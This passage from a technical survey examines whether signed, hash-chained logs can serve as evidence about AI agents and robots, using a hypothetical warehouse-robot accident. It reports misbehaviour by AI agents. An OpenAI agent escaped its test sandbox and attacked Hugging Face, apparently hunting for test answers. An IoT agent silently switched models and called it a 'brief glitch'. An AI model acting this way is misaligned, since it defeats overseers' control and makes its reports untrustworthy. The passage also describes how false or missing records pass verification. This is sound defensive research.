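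Intel stated that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with the physical access these memory attacks require, and that it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which can help against Battering RAM. Battering RAM's inventors told SecurityWeek that a more advanced interposer might also work on DDR5 memory, and about a month later TEE.fail showed that DDR5 was vulnerable to interposition. Intel kept its position in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not provide mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, in Intel's view, an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors.

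This position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and trusts the cloud provider to guard the building, but much less so when the evidence is supposed to hold against the server's owner. The logistics company might run its planning agent on its own machines and show the court a TRACE record from them. AMD and Intel support TRACE as evidence that does not depend on the operator's word, yet they exclude attacks by the operator, who is best placed to carry them out. The same record from a rented server is stronger evidence if the cloud provider has no stake in the dispute.

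A stolen attestation credential can also be used away from the machine it came from. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys let "any hacker" pose as genuine SGX hardware. Chuang and colleagues used stolen keys to sign false attestations for Intel's newer TDX, and they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own while running programs without protection. An appraiser that accepts every genuine Intel processor would accept these forgeries. Some services have therefore begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. Such a list ties the evidence to particular machines in known places, but anyone relying on it must also trust whoever compiles it.

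### Why physical access matters more for robots

Data centres have guards, cameras and visitor lists, so an insider who opens a server risks leaving a trace in records that someone else keeps. R17 is kept overnight in its owner's warehouse, where the owner has more than enough time for the two to three hours that the faulTPM attack takes. A thief or a technician may have the same opportunity. Anyone can also buy an identical robot and practise on it first.

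The people with that access may also be parties to the dispute. After the accident, the logistics company has both the robot and a reason to change its log. In the Florida crash, the car's computer stayed in police storage, which protected the evidence inside it better than a chip alone would have. Taking a robot away from its owner soon after an accident protects its key in the same way, unless someone has already extracted the key.

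### What one extracted key does to the log

Suppose the company extracts R17's signing key three days after the accident. It can then sign any record as R17, on any computer, with any time and counter value, because signing no longer involves the real counter. The forgeries remain convincing until somebody notices and revokes the robot's certificate.

Extracting a key also casts doubt on records signed before the extraction. A signature contains no reliable date, so a forger with the key can backdate new records. Once an extraction is known or plausible, even a genuine signature loses most of its value unless other evidence supports it. Changing the key after every record limits the damage, as long as the device erased the old keys. The faulTPM attack weakens that protection, because an attacker with the chip's secrets might also decrypt an old copy of its storage and find earlier keys there.

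Once a witness holds a commitment to a record, that record is safe from later changes. The cloud side has had R17's signature on d₆ since 14:14:10, but the signature can protect the maker or the worker only if someone besides the company also keeps it. If an independent witness also received d₆ that afternoon, an extraction three days later cannot alter D1 to D6.

Extracting the key three days before the accident would be far worse, because the company could then prepare false log entries for the offline minutes on another computer and submit them when the connection returned. The witness would countersign the log because it would be consistent and its signatures would be valid. A checkpoint establishes what the key's holder submitted and when, but not who held the key.

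Cheap attacks also help a signer who wants to disown a genuine record. If R17's log contains a signed order for door 9, the company can point to a published attack and suggest that a stranger obtained the company's cloud key. The court would then need to know where the signing hardware stood, who could open it, and whether a known attack works on that model. The company's claim is much easier to believe if the key was in a robot that anyone on the night shift could reach than if it was in a guarded data centre, where the company would have to explain how the stranger got in.

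## Experiments on whether a verified log is complete and true

An operator who wants to hide an action can leave it out of the log. This is easier than extracting a key, which takes skill, equipment and time alone with the hardware. The chain still verifies because the records it does contain are correctly linked. Software can also omit actions by accident. A proof and several experiments from 2026 show how far such omissions weaken a verified log and what can expose them.

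### One log, two possible histories

Suppose the logistics company claims that in March R17 opened doors only on signed commands. Zhao examines when an auditor can confirm a claim of this kind. The auditor follows a fixed rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The argument applies the comparison of two possible worlds from the first section to this claim:

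1. Take a history in which the claim is true. R17 opened door 7 forty times in March, each time on a signed command, and logged every opening.
2. Add one event. On 14 March R17 also opened door 9 without a command, and its software wrote nothing.
3. Compare what the auditor receives. The records, signatures, hash chain and witnessed checkpoints are identical in both histories, because a checkpoint covers only what R17 submitted.
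4. A rule that reads only this material must return the same verdict for both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" wrong for the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

The same reasoning applies to outside records that the extra event would not change. For example, the building's door-controller log helps only if it would record door 9 opening.

Zhao's model assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party cannot alter those records. Real gateways drop entries and real operators sometimes invent them, but this only makes confirmation harder, so the negative result still holds.

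Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. If the door controller's log shows that R17 opened door 9, and a complete log of commands contains no order to open it, the claim is false no matter what else is missing. The assumption about invented entries matters more here, because Zhao also accepts the agent's own entry as proof that an action took place. In the warehouse, the maker would benefit from inventing an order for door 9 in R17's log. The cloud side's signature on each command prevents this, but one party's unsupported entry should not count against another party.

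Approvals raise the same problem when the agent's own software records them. In Zhao's constructed email example, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions held no approval for it. Company policy required the server's approval, so this email alone disproved the claim that every email had complied. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour had been lost during a storage migration. Zhao classifies that case as "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate failing. This avoids falsely accusing an honest operator, but it also gives operators a reason to lose logs that would reveal violations.

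*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* appears to disagree, since it calls its audit records "complete by construction". In that design, every decision that passes through the system's own core automatically produces a record, but an order that reaches a motor by another route involves no such decision. The design also uses links between records to identify missing ones. An auditor could use these links to notice a command without an outcome, but not an action that no surviving record refers to. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal for Agent Flight Recorder and guarantee only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

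Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Confirming the claim about R17 would also require something like a gateway that no action can bypass. Zhao did not test the method on a running agent.

### False records under a valid chain

Dai and colleagues did test agents as they ran. In their benchmark, Hearsay, they ran five harnesses (the programs that run an agent's tools and write its log) on fourteen programming tasks of up to seven minutes each. They repeated the tasks with models from three vendors, for 364 runs in total.

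A further 28 runs used a harness called aider, with a hash chain added to its log and its code changed to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The test mainly demonstrates what the definition of a hash chain already implies.

The unplanned losses are more informative. The unmodified SWE-agent harness, which drops replies containing several tool calls, left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Across all the harnesses, 33 of the 365 records that the researchers had not altered were misleading, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. The rest were sound, but a reader could not tell from a record whether it was sound or misleading.

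The benchmark's audit of sixteen agent frameworks found none with a record that outsiders can check independently. Thirteen keep no append-only log for audits. The other three keep such a log, but each framework writes its own, and only one adds a checksum.

Language models made these judgements from the source code, and the human spot check did not include this property. On other properties, two people agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, just under the 80% required in advance, so the researchers drew no conclusions about those properties. Models from two vendors agreed with each other, which makes a large error about outside records unlikely. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

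### What careful readers noticed

An investigator might still try to spot a false record by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues gave records to three language models and a panel of volunteers. With the records, the models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code.

The researchers then made one change in each of 115 records. They removed an item, added one, or altered one, for example by turning a failed test into a pass. Each reader saw one record at a time and judged whether somebody had altered it.

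| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Untouched records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it tended to flag logs as altered whether or not they were. These rates apply to careful forgeries, because the researchers had revised their method until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. A clumsy forger would be caught more often. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, not forensic examiners.

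Missing replies were even harder to detect. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did better with the invented sentences, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who has no reason to suspect a log may therefore repeat false statements from it.

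The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answer and label as corroborated those supported by something other than the agent's own words. The models labeled 18 to 55 percentage points more of their quotations as corroborated than a mechanical check did. A court should not rely on a model's label to establish that the evidence in a log is corroborated.

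### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a separate program that kept its own ledger at two points the harness could not avoid. It logged every request and reply at the connection to the model, and every process that started and every file that changed in the operating system. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record then revealed omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions or changes, which appeared only in the record.

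In the fairest test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no inventions or changes in 84 clean records. It flagged omissions in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent had really dropped those tool calls. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations but is weaker evidence on false alarms, because the rules fixed beforehand flagged 37 of its 115 clean records. That number fell to one only after the researchers had seen the records and added exceptions.

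They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert falsehoods that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had occurred. After a one-line change let each ledger entry account for only one item in the record, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness.

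The ledger's weak point is the operator, who runs the machine that keeps it. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger byte for byte. In a dispute about a cloud agent, the provider may already have an independent record, provided it stores the calls and is willing to release them.

In the hardest experiment, which had 14 runs, a small program changed the output of any failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger's record of model traffic therefore contained the same false line. However, the operating system had separately logged the test program's exit code, which signalled the failure. This exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

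### From a coding sandbox to a robot

The 28 valid chains over false records are as relevant to R17 as to a programming agent, because a hash chain works the same way whatever the records describe. The detection rates are harder to apply to R17. A programming agent acts through processes and files, which an operating system can log exactly, and the researchers blocked every network route out of the sandbox except the one they monitored. R17 acts on doors, pallets and people, but a person can open a door without R17, and sensor readings are too approximate to compare byte for byte. The programming tasks were also short, and none included a network failure like R17's twelve minutes offline.

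The experiments fit the cloud side much better than the robot. The planning agent calls a model and sends its commands through software, so an outside ledger could show that it had sent an order for door 9 without logging it. The robot's case most resembles the falsified test result. If R17's map has doors 7 and 9 swapped, every program that uses the map will record "door 7", and only an observation of the door itself can reveal the error.

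### Three agents in a house

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* reports measurements from physical equipment. Its three agents communicated over MQTT, a protocol common in smart homes that relays messages through a central program called the broker. On average, 117 milliseconds passed between an agent's command and a confirmed change in a light, too little time for anyone to step in.

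The researchers first examined 100 commands from cooperative agents. Every command carried a sender, a time, an identifier, a message type and the details of the action. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes action coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in a record, from record fidelity, whether the entries contain enough to reconstruct what happened. The home test found high fidelity but did not measure coverage, because it started from messages that had been sent and did not look for actions without a message.

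Next, the researchers sent hostile messages. The broker accepted a command without a sender, a command under another agent's name, a replay of an old command, and a message sent directly to a safety channel. The network's encryption kept outsiders out but did not show which member had sent a message. The forgeries also led the coordinating agent to treat the whole channel as untrusted and refuse genuine orders from its operator until a person confirmed them through a separate messaging app.

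In another test, the researchers sent the agent on the phone 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could process. The agent's software switched to a model on Anthropic's servers without notifying anyone. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the messages on the broker looked normal. The switch was visible only in captured network traffic, which contained ten lookups of Anthropic's address. The researchers describe this as a fallback from a local model to the cloud, but their equipment list says the phone used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts, so it is unclear whether the first model ran locally.

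Finally, the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi. Reaching the phone again over USB took 35.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent restoring the network. In a separate test, reconnecting to the broker took about 9 milliseconds. They treat the 35.7 seconds as an upper bound because the USB connection is a developer tool, and a phone would normally switch to a mobile network, probably faster. That bound doesn't apply to a robot whose only connection is the warehouse Wi-Fi.

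Signed records would have prevented only some of these failures.

| Failure | Would signed records have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Missing or false sender | Yes, if each agent has its own key and the broker or receiver rejects messages without a valid signature |
| Replayed command | Only with a sequence number or expiry under the signature, and a receiver that checks it |
| Direct message to the safety channel | Partly: a signature identifies the sender, but the broker also needs a list of who may use the channel |
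| Distrust of genuine orders | Probably, if the agent acts on the result of the signature check |
| Unannounced switch to a cloud model | No, unless the software records the switch; a log without it would still verify |
| 35.7-second blackout | No: a chain keeps the order of the records written offline, but nobody can monitor or stop the agent in the meantime |

The researchers recommend separate keys, replay protection and channel permissions, but did not build or test them. They later added a fifth machine whose agent receives copies of the other agents' messages and keeps a versioned history of relevant events, but cannot issue commands. This agent is a second writer, but without signatures it would record a forged sender as if it were real.

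### Gateways and independence

Zhao recommends that operators name a second writer for every class of consequential action and regularly check its record and the agent's against each other. The simplest choice is a gateway, a component that every such action must pass through. In the warehouse, the door controller could log each request and unlock a door only when R17 presents a signed command. If R17 can also push a door open, the controller's log will miss some openings unless the controller also has a sensor.

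Whether a gateway is independent depends on whom the verifier distrusts. In Zhao's email example, the firm's IT department runs the mail gateway, separately from the team that runs the agent. That is enough for an internal auditor who suspects the agent or its team. The injured worker's lawyer has to consider that the whole company may be hiding something, and a door controller that the company manages offers little protection against that. The building's landlord or an outside alarm company would be a more convincing second writer.

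### Receipts signed by the receiver

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for what it received and did. The agent's owner can then check the agent's activity without trusting the agent or the company that runs it.

The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed credential that also contains the owner's public encryption key. Changing that key would invalidate the token's signature, so the agent cannot redirect the receipts to somebody else. The protocol has the following steps:

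1. The agent calls a service and presents its token, and the service verifies the token's signature.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the encrypted package with its own key.
5. It submits the package to a transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
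6. Later, the owner computes the hash of the token and asks each trusted log for the packages filed under it.
7. For each package, the owner confirms that it came from the log it names, verifies the proof of inclusion and the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

Figuera measured processing time and package size on an Apple M2 laptop. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. A signed package was 467 bytes regardless of input size. At the speed measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The timings exclude network delay because the transparency log was simulated inside the test program. A service could submit the receipt after replying to the agent, so the agent wouldn't have to wait.

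Figuera acknowledges several gaps. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, so the owner cannot distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service can collude with the operator, or sign an old event again as if it were new. A log can also return ten valid receipts when twenty exist. To detect this, the owner would have to download the whole log, use several independent logs, or obtain a signed statement that the response is complete, which the current version does not provide. An owner who loses the decryption key loses access to every past receipt.

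The largest gap is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 because services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera also reports that none of seven similar systems has the receiving service sign. But one of them, Signet, seems to be an exception, since the paper describes its server signing responses with its own key.

In the warehouse, the door controller could sign a receipt for opening door 9 and submit it once the network returned. But the logistics company owns and runs the agent, so it would hold the only key that decrypts the receipt. The worker's lawyer could learn that the door controller had submitted a receipt but could not read it. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts so that a regulator can read them too, but the current version does not do this. After an accident, an independent investigator would also need to be able to decrypt them.

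### Sensors for physical effects

A door controller's receipt may show only that the controller released the lock, so showing that the door moved requires a measurement. *WaveVerif* (2025) proposes checking a robot's movements from the sounds it makes, because conventional security protects a robot's messages and control software but often cannot show what the robot physically did. A microphone outside the robot needs no access to its software, so an intruder on R17 could not edit the recording through the robot.

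A contact switch on each door would give more direct evidence in this dispute, if it reported to a recorder that neither the company nor the maker controls. It could show which door opened and, with a reliable clock, when. It would not show whether R17 or a person opened the door, so the court would still need a camera image or the robot's position. Someone who cannot alter the log may tamper with the sensor instead, as some lorry drivers do with the tachographs that record their driving time.

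### The case for a self-kept log

Second writers cost money, need someone's cooperation and record only some events, whereas an operator can start its own sealed log in an afternoon. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free package of about 5,300 lines by Brian Kuan that a developer can add to an agent with one line of code. The package writes one hash-chained entry for each action, and anyone can check the chain without a key or an account. When a customer's security team asks what an agent did with the customer's data, the vendor can provide a file the customer can test, rather than a written assurance.

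Without an outside witness, an operator can still delete an embarrassing day's entries and rebuild the chain. Kuan has a commercial interest in this point because he intends to fund the project with a hosted witness service, but the earlier proofs support it. He told Help Net Security that vendors adopt such logs because they help close deals. He also said most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

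The strongest argument for a self-kept log is that the company has to write it before knowing which other evidence will appear, and cannot change it once a witness holds the head. Suppose that six months after the accident, the landlord finds a recording from the switch on door 9 showing an opening that is missing from the company's log. The company cannot go back and insert a harmless explanation. With an ordinary log, it could adjust its account to fit each new piece of evidence. The sealed log therefore makes an outside record more valuable, even if nobody planned to compare the two.

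Some events also have no outside observer. Only R17's own software can record which map it loaded or which rule it applied when the connection failed. Sealing the log can stop the maker from rewriting these entries after learning what the injured worker's lawyer intends to argue, but it cannot prove that the entries are true.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability on its own systems. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, took over an outside machine, and attacked Hugging Face from there. OpenAI infers that the agent was looking for the answers to its test.

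Hugging Face changed how it described its evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, refers to the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. The summary of its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, refers to about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". While stopping the attack, the investigators had retrieved some of the agent's logs from the outside machine, which they then matched with the company's own platform logs. Hugging Face's online replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives an exact total of 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. This total covers only recovered actions, and the agent may have taken more.

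A hash chain on the outside machine would not have helped much, because the agent had administrator rights there and could have deleted or rewritten the log. Sending each record to another machine as the agent acted would have preserved more of the log.

The partial logs are good evidence that the intrusion happened, particularly where a recovered command matches an entry in Hugging Face's own logs. They are much weaker evidence of what the agent did not do. In the timeline's summary, quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face states that the agent accessed no customer content except five datasets. By Zhao's argument, this claim needs records that would show any further access. The recovered agent logs are incomplete, so the claim depends on the company's platform logs, and the agent had gained control of some of that platform's machines.

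OpenAI's records of the model's calls may fill part of the gap, since OpenAI ran the evaluation and the agent needed a model to choose its actions. Those records could cover actions whose logs on the outside machine are lost. Comparing them with the 17,613 recovered actions, in both directions, would give a better idea of how many are missing.

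## Measurements of speed, storage and lost records

A log can lose records even when nobody is hiding anything, because under heavy load events arrive faster than the logging software can process them, and the software discards the excess. The time spent on hashing and signing therefore affects completeness as well as speed, both on the small computer in a robot and on the server that collects records from a whole fleet.

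### Records lost under load

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* measures such losses in detail. Its system, Nitro, records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. An intruder who gains control of the machine will try to erase the records of the calls that led to the break-in. Nitro therefore computes a MAC on each record immediately, inside the core of the operating system, and then replaces the key.

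Three design choices make it fast. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for one another. Records are compact, averaging 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit service. Finished records stay in memory and move towards the disk only about once a second.

The researchers tested Nitro on a 36-core virtual machine. Its overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems in stress tests, such as a simulated mail server, and 2 to 10 times lower with ordinary programs, such as a web browser. They also counted the records each system lost in seven stress tests.

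| System | Protection | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | MACs | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's MACs added | MACs | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | None | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | MACs | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 alone accounts for the loss of 31% to 98% that the paper's introduction attributes to "other logging systems". QuickLog2 extends Linux's standard audit service, which discards records under load, and it lost at least 90% in six of the seven tests. NoDrop loses no records by design because it makes programs wait while it logs their actions, but its overhead was more than ten times Nitro's. On a robot, avoiding lost records this way could delay motor commands.

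A lost record can mislead a court in two ways, depending on when the software lost it. If R17 drops "door 9 opened" before adding it to the chain, the log still verifies and the loss goes unnoticed. If R17 drops the record afterwards, verification fails and an honest company appears to have forged the log. Nitro computes the MAC before it stores the record in its buffer, so losing a record from a full buffer would make verification fail. An intruder could also cause a loss by flooding the logger with harmless events just before opening the door. A partial remedy is to number every event as it occurs and log a statement such as "records 812 to 840 lost, buffer full", which shows the gap and states its cause but doesn't recover the contents.

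A variant called Nitro-R discards repeats of the same call within a second. This removed 88% of the records in the stress tests, but the paper reports zero loss for Nitro-R because it does not count the discarded repeats as lost. Repeats can matter as evidence, since two identical door commands half a second apart may show that the first one failed. The researchers recommend plain Nitro where the integrity of the log matters more than speed.

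Nitro's MACs are also of little use to outsiders, who would need the secret to check them. Signing every record would solve this, but *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 102 microseconds per software signature on an ordinary eight-core computer, which limits one core to fewer than 10,000 records a second. Signing Nitro's running tag periodically would not help, because anyone able to check the tag could construct different records that match it. A device that must convince outsiders needs a hash chain and a periodic signature on the chain's latest hash.

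### What it costs an agent in the cloud

Hashing takes very little time compared with the time a model takes to answer. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library written in Python, took 22 microseconds per chained record, or about 44,600 records a second on one core. That is 93 times as long as adding an unprotected record to a list in memory, but far below the maximum of one millisecond per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues set as a design goal for their recorder.

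Systems that also check permissions take longer. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) needed about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, roughly 0.02% of a model call that lasts a second. *Proof of Execution* (2026) added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, including the time to decide whether to allow the action. This was 66% overhead on a minimal task but 4% on a batch of fifty. These were small tests on single machines, and *ATI*'s did not cover heavy load or thousands of agents.

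### One server for thousands of devices

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a log for smart devices that leaves most of the work to a trusted third party, the notary. For each record, the device computes two hashes, one of the record itself and one that extends the device's hash chain. It sends the record hashes and timestamps to the notary in batches, each with the newest chain value.

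The notary builds one hash tree per device per hour and positions each record by its timestamp. An hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so a 22-bit number can give each one its own position. Most positions stay empty, and the notary skips the empty branches. When the hour ends, it extracts 16 bits from each of 4,096 nodes partway up the tree. It keeps these bits and the root, and eventually deletes the rest.

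If somebody later alters the device's log, the recomputed root no longer matches, and the stored bits show which slice of the hour contains the change. The notary chooses the bit positions at random and keeps them secret, because a forger who knew them could try variants of a false record until the bits matched. With secret positions, one altered record has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the stored bits. The change then couldn't be located, though the root would still show that something had changed. Koisser and Sadeghi's parameters give slices of 1.024 seconds, although they describe the resolution as finer than a second.

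The notary stores 8,240 bytes per device per hour, however many records the device writes. This is about 72 MB a year for one device and 72 TB for a million devices. The paper gives 69 MB and 66 TB because it uses binary units. The stored data can be used to locate tampering but contains no records, so someone still has to keep the log.

In a ten-minute test, a Python prototype on a 64-core server processed 718,703 records a second. If each robot writes 50 records a second, one such server could serve about 14,000 robots. Memory might run out sooner, because an hour of record hashes from 10,000 of these robots takes 58 GB before the notary adds any branches, and the test server had 256 GB. The robots would also have to send 1.4 TB of hashes a day, which the notary would condense to about 2 GB for storage. Koisser and Sadeghi counted the operations on the devices but did not time them on real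 hardware.

The notary can also issue receipts. The building's door controller could obtain a short proof that R17 had logged the opening of door 9, and the proof would remain valid even if R17's disk burned. Koisser and Sadeghi suggest the device's manufacturer or a regulator as the notary. The manufacturer is a party to the warehouse dispute, so the regulator would be the better choice there.

### How long a chip takes to sign

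How quickly a device can sign its own log depends on the speed of its signing chip. The best collection of timings comes from wolfSSL, which publishes its own benchmarks of its *wolfTPM* software library on ten TPMs. *A Quantitative Comparison Between Renesas's Trusted Secure IP Cryptographic Hardware* (Noseda and Künzli, 2022) reports timings for two secure elements and a security engine built into a processor. wolfSSL's *Updated Post-Quantum Benchmarks for ML-KEM and ML-DSA on STM32* includes a timing for the same algorithm, ECDSA with 256-bit keys, running in software on a small processor.

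| Signer | Time per ECDSA signature | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Ten TPMs | 17 to 190 ms | wolfSSL |
| Infineon OPTIGA Trust M secure element | 65.5 ms | Noseda and Künzli |
| NXP SE050 secure element | 44.5 ms | Noseda and Künzli |
| Security engine inside a Renesas processor | About 1.5 ms | Noseda and Künzli |
| Software on an STM32 microcontroller | 9.4 ms | wolfSSL |
| Software on an ordinary computer | 0.1 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |

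Nine of the ten TPMs produce fewer than 50 signatures a second. With the older RSA algorithm and 2,048-bit keys, the same chips take 52 to 541 milliseconds per signature.

Signing in software with Ed25519, another common algorithm, is much faster than signing with a TPM. The 174 microseconds in *ATI* covers every check on a request, and most of that time is spent verifying Ed25519 signatures. Signing with Ed25519 is normally quicker than verifying, so even the fastest TPM takes roughly a hundred times as long to sign as software on a laptop. A robot's computer may be slower than a laptop, which would narrow the gap.

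Some of the slowness may be deliberate. The SE050's timings hardly varied, which Noseda and Künzli attribute to protection against timing attacks, which TPM-Fail used to calculate private keys. The two secure elements took 31 and 44 milliseconds to hash 32 bytes, while the engine inside the processor took about 6 microseconds. Hashing 50 records inside a secure element would take at least a second and a half, so R17's main processor has to build the chain and pass only the head to the secure element.

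### Signing once a second

Suppose R17 writes 50 records a second and its chip needs 100 milliseconds per signature. Signing every record would take five seconds of chip time for each second of operation. R17 can instead sign the head of the hash chain once a second, which covers all earlier records and uses the chip only a tenth of the time.

The price is a delay before the signature covers a record. With r records a second, an interval T between signatures and a signing time s, the number of records waiting is at most about

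r × (T + s) = 50 × (1 + 0.1) = 55

because a record written just after R17 passes a head to the chip has to wait for the next head and then for the signature on it. If the chip signs without pause, T falls to 0.1 seconds and the maximum to 10 records. A better arrangement for most robots is to sign once a second and also immediately after important events. R17 could request a signature as soon as door 9 opened or its contact sensor triggered.

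An intruder who takes over R17 can rewrite records unnoticed while they wait for the chip to sign them, unless each record has a MAC made with a changing key. Signed records still need a witness or a chip counter to guard against replacement. During the twelve minutes offline, R17 would write 36,000 records that no remote witness could confirm until the connection returned.

Signing uses a negligible amount of energy for a robot. Noseda and Künzli measured 2.5 and 4.2 millijoules per signature for the two secure elements and their host processor in a low-power setting, so signing every second takes at most a tenth of a watt-hour a day. Small sensors have less energy available. *Energy-Aware Digital Signatures for Embedded Medical Devices* (2019) estimated that an 8-bit controller could make 14,235 Ed25519 signatures on a 2,200 mAh battery, enough for about ten days at one signature a minute.

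### Storage for 10,000 robots

An ECDSA or Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes. A signature with ML-DSA-65, an algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers, takes 3,309. For a fleet of 10,000 robots, the totals are:

| Interval between signatures | Records waiting per robot, at most | 64-byte signatures per day | ML-DSA-65 signatures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 55 | 55 GB | 2.9 TB |
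| 10 seconds | 505 | 5.5 GB | 286 GB |
| 1 minute | About 3,000 | 0.9 GB | 48 GB |

Each algorithm sets its own signature size. The fleet size, the 50 records a second and the 100 milliseconds are assumptions. The 100 milliseconds is cautious for ECDSA, since nine of the ten TPMs are faster.

The records take more total space than either kind of signature. If each record took 200 bytes, the smallest of four averages that Koisser and Sadeghi collected, the fleet would write 8.6 TB of records a day. Signing once a second would add less than 1% to that with 64-byte signatures and about a third with ML-DSA-65. Once a witness holds a later checkpoint, the operator can discard most of the earlier signatures and keep those from around the time of an accident.

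ML-DSA also makes signing times less predictable, because the algorithm discards unsuitable candidate signatures and tries again. In *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026) made 10,000 signatures with the smaller ML-DSA-44 on a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. One in a hundred took 584 milliseconds or longer, and the slowest took 1,157, so a device signing every second would occasionally not finish one signature before the next was due. In *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 4 took only 15.6 milliseconds per ML-DSA-44 signature.

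These timings are for software on general-purpose processors. *Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a signing device whose microcontroller took a median of 157 milliseconds per ML-DSA-65 signature. The device also contains a common secure element, the ATECC608, but the largest slot in that chip's data memory holds 416 bytes and the private key takes 4,032, so the key was stored in the microcontroller's ordinary flash memory. On an earlier board, before Bin Junaid switched on its read protection, a debugger copied the key, and the copied key produced a valid signature without the device.

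### Power cuts, worn memory and bad links

Most of these benchmarks ran on healthy machines with steady power, and many were short. For example, wolfSSL's figure for each TPM comes from about a second of continuous signing. These tests may not show how logging performs over a robot's years of work or when something breaks, which is when the log matters most.

Nitro's loss figures count only records discarded under load and exclude those lost in a power cut. With the researchers' settings, a finished record can stay in memory for up to 1.2 seconds before it moves towards the disk. If an accident cuts the power, the records still in memory are lost, and they may include the event in dispute. Writing to disk more often shortens this delay but raises the overhead that Nitro was built to reduce. A small reserve of power that lasts long enough for a final write would avoid the trade-off.

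Frequent writing also wears out flash memory. At one signature a second, a chip counter that rises with every signature increases 31.5 million times a year, compared with about 526,000 at one a minute. Noseda and Künzli note that the protected memory in secure elements wears out much sooner than a microcontroller's ordinary flash, but they did not test either to failure. A designer therefore has to check the chip's rated number of writes before choosing the signing interval.

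Koisser and Sadeghi assume unreliable connections, but their speed test ran inside one server. If all 10,000 robots lost their connection for twelve minutes and then reconnected together, they would bring a backlog of 360 million records while still producing 500,000 new ones a second. At the measured speed, the server would need about 27 minutes to catch up, even if the network could carry everything at once. Until then, the notary would have no protected copy of the newest hashes, and a robot that failed might lose its records.

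*Mandato* plans a more relevant test for the cloud side. It would restart the logging component and interrupt the service that makes its decisions, then measure what share of the calls observed at the receiving end have a matching record. The target is 100%, and the plan treats any gap as "a defect, not a statistic". An equivalent test for a robot would cut the power at random moments during thousands of door openings and compare the surviving log with the door controller's.

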